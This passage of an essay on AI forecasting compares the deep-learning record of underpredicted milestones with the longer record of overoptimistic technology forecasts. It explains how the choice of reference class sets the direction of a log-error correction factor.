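# Choosing a Reference Class for AI Forecasts: The Deep-Learning Record or the Longer Record of Technology Forecasting

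## What is a reference class, and how can it reverse a correction to an AI forecast?

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting estimate for a new case. If a publisher estimates a new novel's sales from the sales of earlier novels, the earlier novels are the reference class. The base rate is how often, or by how much, something happened within the class. Forecasters of artificial intelligence also use reference classes to correct new forecasts for the errors of old ones. If earlier forecasters predicted dates that were too late by a fairly regular margin, the obvious correction is to move today's forecast earlier by about that margin.

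Correcting a new AI forecast for past errors requires deciding which past forecasts to learn from. The deep-learning record consists of the AI forecasts since about 2012 that have been checked. Deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, trains a program made of many layers of adjustable numbers on large amounts of data. Most forecasts in this record were underpredictions, meaning that the outcome came sooner or reached a higher level than forecast. The long technology record consists of checked forecasts about technologies of all kinds, going back to about 1890. People usually read it as a history of overprediction, with outcomes that came late, fell short or never came. A new AI forecast belongs to both collections, but the deep-learning record suggests moving it earlier, while the long technology record suggests moving it later.

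AI forecasts often concern a capability milestone, which is a stated level of performance by an AI system. The level may be a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, for example a 10% chance that AI reaches the milestone within four years and a 50% chance that it does so within ten. The date at which the probability reaches 50%, called the median, is then used as the single forecast date. Some forecasts come from superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on geopolitics and economics. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) notes, from research on the best forecasters, that they typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

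### The outside view

The advice to start from past cases goes back to a report by two psychologists for the US military's research agency (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977). *Intuitive Prediction* distinguishes singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. People rely on singular information even when it is scanty, and neglect distributional information even when they have it. In planning, this leads to what Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take despite long experience of missing their own deadlines. They do so partly because they underestimate the combined risk of many unlikely mishaps. A building goes up on time only if every delivery arrives, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If there are ten independent hazards of 5% each, the chance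 of at least one is 40%.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, traced over-optimistic forecasts to an "inside view" of the problem, which relies on the details of the case at hand. Their remedy was to take an "outside view" and estimate from past cases, for example by asking how long similar projects usually last.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's favourite illustration. Kahneman was on a team writing a new high-school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then one of them asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert replied that about 40% had given up, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He also thought the present team was slightly below average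 in resources and potential. He had known this history when the team made its guesses but had not consulted it. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar, turned the idea into a procedure for large construction projects. The planner picks a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. Working for the UK Department for Transport, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi compiled cost overruns by type of project, including 172 completed road schemes. A road planner who will accept a 20% risk of going over budget must add 32% to the estimate, and a rail planner must add 57%. Planners first used these figures in 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had added a quarter to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of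 about £320 million. Reviewers added 57% to the base cost instead and got £400 million. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) records that British transport and Treasury guidance requires such additions to cost estimates.

That 1.57 is a correction factor: forecasters multiply the original forecast by it to allow for past error. AI forecasters want a similar factor for waiting times, but the founders of the method were more cautious about this use than some of their followers. Kahneman and Tversky cited predicting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as a problem with little or no relevant distributional information. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to choose for "new and unfamiliar technologies".

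Kahneman and Tversky offered a partial solution: change the quantity being forecast. The development costs of two unlike technologies are hard to compare, but the percentages by which the projects overran their budgets are easier to compare, because planners on many kinds of project share the habits that make them unrealistic. The same approach makes it possible to correct AI forecasts. A capability that has never existed has no past arrivals to count, but there are many past forecasts, and each one that has come due has an error.

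### One case, many classes

Flyvbjerg's list of project types contains a small example of what can go wrong. It puts "guided buses on wheels" under roads and "guided buses on tracks" under rail. At the 20% risk level, a £100 million guided-bus budget becomes £132 million under roads and £157 million under rail.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. According to Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, it arises when someone wants to assign a probability to an event that can be classified in several ways, and the probability changes with the classification. Hájek argues that every main interpretation of probability has a version of the problem, although many think it affects only frequentists, who define probability as a frequency within a class. A forecaster therefore cannot avoid it by treating the probability as a personal degree of belief.

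Estimates of AI risk can differ enormously between reference classes. Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence, a system more capable than people across the board, causes human extinction. One class is the emergence of a far more intelligent species, where the weighted average share of existing species wiped out by the newcomers is 6.69%. Another is alleged threats to humanity, including asteroids and bioweapons, where the average is about 0.005%, more than a thousand times lower. Depending on how the classes are combined, the starting estimates for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

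Critics of such exercises complain of "reference-class tennis", in which two sides keep proposing rival classes and end up with the views they would have reached by intuition. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low number depends on. Both points are true and useful, but the forecaster still has to choose a class.

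The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, illustrates this rule with Roland, a 32-year-old Austrian man. Suppose that 27.3% of Austrian men smoke, but 35.7% of those aged 32 do. The probability that Roland smokes should then be 35.7%. Thorn (2016), in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, supports this intuition with a proof about forecasters who must give the same probability to all cases they cannot tell apart. Under any scoring rule that rewards honest reporting, none of them can do better than the one who uses the exact frequency in the most specific class available.

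The proof needs exact frequencies, which narrow classes seldom provide because they have fewer members. Wallmann asks what to believe about Roland if the figure for men of 32 is only "between 20% and 50%". Reichenbach's rule requires reliable statistics but doesn't specify how reliable they must be, and attempts to sharpen it can give odd results. In a version by Kyburg and Teng, the forecaster uses the broad class's precise figure as long as it falls inside the narrow class's range. If the broad figure is 20% and the narrow range is 20–60%, the answer is 20%. If the broad figure is 19% instead, the forecaster discards the broad class and the answer becomes the entire range from 20% to 60%.

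Sometimes two reference classes overlap without either containing the other. A ten-year AI forecast belongs both with AI forecasts made since 2012 and with ten-year forecasts of technology in general. Few cases with known outcomes belong to both classes, because a ten-year AI forecast has reached its target date only if someone made it by 2016. On the usual reading of Reichenbach, we can conclude nothing when the overlap lacks data, although Thorn disputes this in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*. More data of the ordinary kind would not settle the matter. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many simultaneous predictions but cannot solve it for an individual one, and the arrival of a particular AI milestone is an individual case.

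The deep-learning record is a narrower class within the record of technology forecasts. Under Reichenbach's rule, forecasters should therefore use it if its statistics are reliable enough. People who accept the rule can still disagree about the direction of correction if they disagree about whether the statistics meet that condition.

### What people call an outside view

Loose language makes the choice harder to see. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complained that people who discuss AI apply the phrase to many unrelated methods. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's list includes:

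- counting outcomes in a reference class
- extrapolating a trend
- averaging several methods
- deferring to expert surveys or markets
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction

One well-known model of AI timelines appears on both the list of things people call outside views and the companion list for inside views. Kokotajlo argues that "outside view" originally meant reference class forecasting, and that other methods now benefit from that method's good reputation without having earned it. He proposes that people stop using the phrase and name the method they mean.

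In a later review, one reader objected that the distinction is real and that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a word. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder advice, to say more precisely what one means, "very sensible", but stood by the original advice. The milder advice is enough here because bias correction is the most important item on the list. A forecaster who doubles the predicted wait because AI people are excitable has chosen both the direction and the size of the correction by intuition. Kokotajlo accepts that this may be a valid technique but denies that it is an outside view in the original sense, which would require a set of past cases and a measured error.

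### From past errors to a corrected date

The simplest measure is the signed timing error, which is the actual date minus the forecast date. It is negative if the event came early and positive if it came late. Kahneman's team expected to need about two years and took eight, so its signed timing error was about +6 years.

Raw years are awkward to average, since a two-year miss is large for a three-year forecast and small for a thirty-year one. Ratios of waiting times handle this better, and their logarithms better still. The log error of a forecast is

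log error = ln(actual wait ÷ forecast wait).

An event that takes twice as long as forecast has a log error of +0.69, and one that takes half as long has a log error of −0.69, so their mean is zero. The correction factor is *e* raised to the mean log error of the reference class. A factor below 1 moves a forecast earlier, and one above 1 moves it later.

In this example, a new forecast puts a milestone 10 years away. The figures in this table are illustrative, and each class contains three invented past forecasts.

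| | Narrow class | Broad class |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast wait → actual wait (years) | 10 → 5; 8 → 4.4; 4 → 2.4 | 10 → 15; 20 → 22; 10 → 11 |
| Signed timing errors (years) | −5; −3.6; −1.6 | +5; +2; +1 |
| Mean log error | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Correction factor | 0.55 | 1.22 |
| Corrected wait for the new forecast | 5.5 years | 12.2 years |

For a forecast made at the end of 2026, the two corrected dates are the middle of 2032 and early 2039. Both corrections start from the same forecast and use the same formula. The choice of class changes the direction of the correction here, whereas in the guided-bus example it changed only the size of the uplift.

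Applying the factor in full assumes that we know nothing about the new case that would help predict how its error will differ from the class average. Kahneman and Tversky's procedure relaxes that assumption. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its type average 4,000. If the publisher can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, predictability is about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate should then keep 0.6 of its distance from the average, which gives 8,800 copies. The same method works for log errors. A forecaster who thinks the 10-year figure is right expects a log error of zero. At a predictability of 0.5, that forecaster should move halfway to the class average, to −0.3 in the narrow class or +0.1 in the broad one. The corrected waits are then 7.4 and 11.1 years, which are closer together than under the full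 correction but still on opposite sides of the original 10.

A mean log error also leaves out every forecast whose event has not happened, because the formula needs an actual wait. If Kahneman's expert had averaged only the teams that finished, the average would have excluded the 40% that gave up. Leaving such cases out makes a class look less prone to overprediction than it is.

Many AI forecasts give a score at a fixed date instead of a date for a fixed score, which flips the sign of the error. Suppose, again for illustration, that the best system scores 20% on a benchmark today, and that forecasters expect it to gain 8 points a year but it gains 16. After two and a half years, the forecast score is 40% and the actual score is 60%, an error of +20 points. The forecast had the score reaching 60% after five years, so the signed timing error at that level is −2.5 years. At the 40% level, which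 the system passed after a year and a quarter, it is −1.25 years. The log error is −0.69 at both levels, which is another reason to prefer it.

Real benchmark scores seldom rise in a straight line. They flatten near the top of the scale, where a two-point error can equal a year or more of progress. In the steep middle of the curve, the same error may equal a few weeks. Converting score errors into years therefore requires assuming a shape for the curve, and the correction factor depends on that assumption.

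## How much did forecasters underestimate deep learning?

### Steinhardt's contests, 2021–2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. He asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. The third tests video recognition, and the fourth tests whether a system still classifies images correctly after someone has altered them to mislead it.

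| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% probability ranges. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% only in 2025, but this happened about three years early, after less than a quarter of the forecast wait (a log error of about −1.45). AI fell short of the forecast only on the altered images.

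In 2021, Steinhardt expected even slower progress on MATH than the contestants forecast, according to a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The contestants' errors are partly excusable, because the prize money came to about $80 per person for each benchmark and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026, and it used software without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI would do better by 2026 than it had already done by June 2022.

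Timing also contributed to the underestimate. Google published the record MATH score, from its language model Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost six points too high. A year later the timing no longer mattered, because the contestants' 2021 forecast for June 2023 was 21% and the score by then was 69.6%.

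Steinhardt also registered forecasts for the 2023 round, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports the results. Steinhardt slightly overpredicted MATH, where the result fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast distribution, and slightly underpredicted MMLU, where the result of 86.4% fell at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly for a second time. Their median in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods should already give about 74%.

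A year after a huge miss, some people who followed the field closely predicted roughly the right level for the next year. Steinhardt suspects that experts who register forecasts are better informed than other experts and try harder. The expert opinions from the year before had been casual remarks in hallways, not registered forecasts. Steinhardt concedes that two benchmarks on one date are thin evidence, but they suggest that a bias in one year's forecasts may not carry over to the next.

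### AI researchers on milestones

The longest series of AI forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It surveys researchers who have published at the main AI conferences. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, covers the December 2024 round.

The 2016 round of the survey asked researchers about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Scott Alexander scored their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article for the magazine Asterisk. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six were late, so Alexander judged that the researchers had been about right. They had forecast that AI would write an acceptable high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander gave the same year for when it did. Only one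 result fell outside their 90% range. They had been nearly sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2023, and it had not.

The split was even overall but differed by subject. According to Planned Obsolescence, games and robotics moved more slowly than the researchers expected, while language and programming moved faster. The researchers expected the six milestones that arrived early to take ten years each, but they took five or six, for a mean log error of about −0.6. Most of the late milestones had still not happened when Alexander wrote, so only a minimum is known for their log errors. For example, the researchers expected the Angry Birds win after four years, but it had not happened after seven, so its log error is at least +0.56.

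The 2022 forecasts look far worse. AI Impacts repeated the questions with the same wording, and Alexander found that nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none came on time or late. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027. OpenAI's ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the median forecasts had placed five, four, five, ten and nine years away.

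Part of that lopsided score was inevitable. The earliest date among the 2022 forecasts was 2024, again for Angry Birds, so in 2023 no forecast could yet have been late. Any recent set of forecasts leans towards underprediction in this way, because early arrivals are counted immediately and late ones only after the forecast date has passed. The same selection effect means that the size of the misses can't be used to correct other forecasts. Applying the mean log error of the five ChatGPT milestones, −3.2, would shorten a ten-year forecast to about five months.

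The low odds the researchers gave these early arrivals are better evidence of bias. They gave eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Well-calibrated forecasters should expect about three such surprises among 32 milestones, but eight occurred within a year or so. These eight are weaker evidence than eight independent misses would be, since ChatGPT accounts for so many of them, but they are hard to explain by the timing of the score alone.

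Researchers did worse in 2022 than in 2016, despite having six more years of evidence. Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds suitable for the difficulty of the task, such as five to ten for something moderately hard, and give the same number whenever anyone asks. If they did this perfectly, every forecast date would have moved six years later between the two surveys, whereas the dates would not have moved if respondents had fixed dates in mind and learned nothing new. The median shift was three years. Alexander also found almost no relation between the order in which researchers expected milestones to be reached and the actual order, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2. A correction factor can't fix the order, because it moves every forecast by the same proportion.

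AI Impacts also asks researchers when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This hasn't happened yet, so the forecasts can't be scored, but their revisions are informative. Researchers gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2061 in the 2016 round, and by 2059 in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported that the date had moved to 2047 by the 2023 round, thirteen years earlier than the paper's final 2022 figure of 2060. Over the same year, the date for full automation of every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116.

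Those two questions mean nearly the same thing, but their answers are 69 years apart, so small changes in such dates should be treated with caution. A thirteen-year revision also shows only that researchers came to think their earlier date was too late, and they could be overreacting. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found the same movement towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They count the agreement as evidence, but warn that too few of these forecasts can be checked yet to show how accurate any of the methods is.

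### The expert panel since 2025

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, began a monthly survey on AI whose questions were easier to check. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. The project's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), notes that nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were announcing. It also reports wide disagreement among the experts. Differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

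One of the panel's benchmarks was FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to more or less exhaust it by the end of 2030. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts with results up to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). His own forecast was bolder than most, with a best score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI therefore reached 32% in at most four months instead of sixteen, a log error of −1.4 or lower.

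FrontierMath also supplies the clearest example of forecasters overestimating progress. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* records that, before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the median respondent in a survey by the AI Digest project predicted a score for the end of 2025 that o3 passed immediately, with 24%. Forecasts then rose sharply. By February 2025 the median on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%. Todd's figure of 40% for that date is 26 points lower, and below the forecasters' middle range of 52% to 78%. Only fifteen people took part, so the median is weak evidence of general opinion. Still, it shows that a jump in AI performance can push forecasters from underestimating progress to overestimating it within a few months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a revised set of problems, so early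 forecasts and late scores may not concern exactly the same test.

Of the panel's forecasts, the one for LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, was overtaken fastest. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of its hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of that year.

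A reader of the institute's post objected that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. When the panel made its forecasts, each leading model had solved one problem, but not all had solved the same one, and three of the 15 had been solved by at least one model. GPT-5.2 raised that total by two. This is a good objection to the size of the jump, since a single problem is worth almost seven points. But it doesn't make the forecast more accurate, because the question was about the best score by any one system, and that score took weeks to reach a level for which the panel had allowed five years.

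A third measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and then finds the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, which it calls the system's "time horizon". At an 80% success rate, the best time horizon was 1.5 hours when the panel answered in April and May 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In just over two weeks, the best time horizon had risen by most of the amount that the panel had expected over eight months. Todd had forecast six hours for the end of 2026,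 and in October still thought that about right.

Revenue has also grown faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined sales of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the figure had already reached $100 billion by July. On a related question, Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of the year, which may prove too high. The panel was closer on AI use at work. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the result as 5.7%. Most also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

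The panel underestimated AI progress, and it has since raised its longer-term forecasts slightly. In 2025 and 2026, its members rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where a technology comparable to electricity scores 8. Among those who answered both times, the average rose by 0.2 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047.

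### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The largest misses in the record concern mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven famous questions, known as the Millennium Prize problems. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* describes one milestone in the 2023 round of the researchers' survey as "Solving long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem". The median answer was 27 years, or about 2050. In December 2024 the median was about 2054, so the expected wait had grown slightly over a year of rapid progress. This fits Alexander's suspicion that respondents choose a number of years from the present rather than a particular date.

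LEAP's question was easier to satisfy, because AI could either solve a Millennium problem or substantially help someone else solve one. The median expert gave that a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

Todd dates AI's first solution of a Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, to September 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on 21 November in *Lean verification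 of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The table below uses November 2026 as the arrival date for every milestone. This is the latest defensible date, and an earlier one would make the errors larger. The researchers' surveys also included a milestone for proving new theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, which the Riemann proof meets too. LEAP's forecast doesn't state a median date, so the table estimates one by drawing a straight line between the 2030 and 2040 probabilities.

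| Forecasters | Milestone | Median date | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2016 | Theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | −1.6 |
| Researchers, 2022 | Theorems fit for top journals | 2037 | −1.2 |
| Researchers, 2023 | Theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | −2.0 |
| Researchers, 2023 | Long-standing unsolved problem | 2050 | −2.2 |
| Researchers, December 2024 | Long-standing unsolved problem | about 2054 | −2.7 |
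| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium problem | about 2038 | about −2.4 |

In years, the December 2024 forecast was off by about 27. A correction factor taken from that row alone would be 0.07.

One burst of progress in the autumn of 2026 decided all six rows of the table, so they are not six separate findings. Forecasters who missed the cause of that burst would miss all six. The LEAP experts also gave the outcome a 10% chance, and events with a 10% chance do happen. The case against their forecast rests on the panel's other misses in mathematics and programming, nearly all of which were in the same direction.

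Some forecasts still depend on how much human help the AI may have. Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the work, which easily meets the LEAP wording. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), requires an AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026, the median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof does not settle that question, and peer review could delay an answer by years however fast AI improves.

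Todd did no better than the panel here, having given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. Todd attributes this estimate to expecting a gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advance, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI forecasts, called that prediction "pure fantasy".

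### Which groups came closest?

Todd ranks the groups by how well they forecast AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though in Todd's view only a little, since what they predicted would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen.

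That is a little in calendar time, a delay of at most a year, but it can be a lot as a ratio. The correction factor is between 1 and 3, and a factor of 3 is a log error of +1.1, nearly as large in magnitude as the contestants' error on MATH in 2021. The distinction hardly matters for a six-month forecast, but applying the same factor to a company leader's five-year forecast could turn it into fifteen years. Todd's rule is based on short-range statements, which don't support applying it to forecasts that long. The leaders also made bolder claims. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, and that date passed without such a system.

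One of the most accurate forecasts on Todd's list is *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. By the estimate Todd cites, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, which corresponds to a correction factor of 1.1 to 1.4. But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have sales of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's were about $65 billion. The scenario described what Kokotajlo and colleagues thought was the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later, so the fact that events are running slightly behind it does not show that their overall forecast was too fast.

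Todd is not a neutral scorer, having argued in March 2025 that general AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and the ranking of company leaders rests on public remarks rather than registered probabilities. But other evidence supports the order of the other groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Experts did not always expect faster progress than superforecasters, though. On METR's time horizons, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, and experts by 2030.

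Todd's explanation for having underestimated progress is useful because it identifies two specific mistakes. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the two, which was too low because the faster rate continued. Todd also treated benchmark points as equal steps. If scores double at a steady pace, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%, so small gains near the bottom of a scale are an early sign of large ones later. Todd corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and reports better forecasts since.

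### How consistent is the sign?

Forecasters erred in different directions on different subjects. They mostly underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and language. But games and robotics lagged behind the 2016 forecasts, resistance to altered images lagged behind the 2021 forecast, and self-driving cars are the best-known case of AI arriving late. Economic effects, except for revenue, have so far been close to what most people expected.

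The evidence is also mixed for forecasts made about a year ahead by people who follow AI closely. Steinhardt's second set of forecasts erred slightly in each direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in AI Digest's 2025 survey was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. Open Philanthropy (2023) found no overall bias in a Metaculus tournament on AI. The large, one-sided errors come mainly from broader panels and from longer-range forecasts.

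That last pattern is partly due to when the forecasts were scored. A 30-year forecast made in 2024 can be scored in 2026 only if the milestone has already arrived, which makes the forecast far too slow. Forecasts that will turn out too fast are still open. Todd's comparison has a milder form of this problem because it includes several forecasts for the end of 2026. By October, AI could already have beaten a year-end forecast but could not yet have fallen short of one. The 2016 survey is closer to a fair test. Nine of the milestones that Alexander left open were forecast for 2026, and any that AI hasn't reached by the end of the year will count as late.

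Forecasts of a score on a fixed date avoid this difficulty if they are scored only after that date, because the result can be above or below the forecast. Hypermind's forecasts for June 2022 were too low on three of four benchmarks, and the two largest misses were far bigger than the single overprediction. For the end of 2025, most forecasters were too low on AI use at work, and the small Metaculus group was much too high on FrontierMath. Underprediction is still the more common error in this smaller set, though not always the larger error. But there are few forecasts, and the biggest miss, on MATH in 2022, depended on a single model's result.

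## Did past technology forecasts come true late, early or not at all?

In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko agrees with the common view that technology forecasts are generally far too optimistic. Forecasts of underwater cities and commuting by helicopter, for instance, did not come true. But he adds that railways, cars, computers and mobile phones were all more successful than people expected. Ken Olsen of the computer maker DEC, for example, doubted that anyone needed a computer at home.

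Anyone can pick examples like these to suit either side, as Luke Muehlhauser complains in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. Believers in long-range forecasting list old forecasts that look prescient, and skeptics list ones that failed badly. Better evidence comes from researchers who check every forecast in a collection. Most of them count how many forecasts came true. Fewer measure whether the events came early or late, which that count can't show.

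### How many came true?

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared half a century of American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. A textbook section, O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, gives Wise's results for 18 areas of technology. The share of correct forecasts ranged from 18% for housing to 78% for new materials, with a median of 45%. The housing and new materials figures are each based on about twenty forecasts.

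Wise also found no significant difference in accuracy between forecasters who predicted change and those who predicted none. This counts against the idea that forecasters erred mainly by expecting too much change, because those who predicted no change should then have been right more often. Expertise in the subject of a forecast made no difference either. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

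The most closely studied list of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute named 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale: "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (a prediction that made the judges wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking).

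Muehlhauser (2017) reports that about 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of "Okay" or better. The judges gave high marks to forecasts of direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business, and low marks to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were correct, compared with no more than half in any other field. Albright attributes the difference to sustained trends in computing that were already visible in 1967.

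We can't tell from a score of 45% whether innovations tended to come earlier or later than forecast unless we know how confident the forecasters were. All 100 innovations had the same deadline, and one that arrived in 1970 counted as correct just like one that arrived in 1999. Kahn and Wiener endorsed all but 5–10% of the list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to arrive by 2000, about twice as many as did. If they had thought each innovation as likely as not to arrive in time, 45% would have been close to what they expected.

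Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener gave most of the 100 innovations a probability of perhaps 65–90%. This is unlikely, because their book follows the main list with 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they describe as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they should have put every innovation on the main list above 83%.

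Either reading makes the list a clear case of overprediction. People sometimes describe Kahn and Wiener's mistake as overconfidence, and because their forecasts had a deadline, correcting that overconfidence makes the predicted dates later. An innovation with a 90% chance of arriving by 2000 has a median arrival date before 2000, but if the chance is lowered to 45%, the median falls after 2000.

### Is getting half right a good record?

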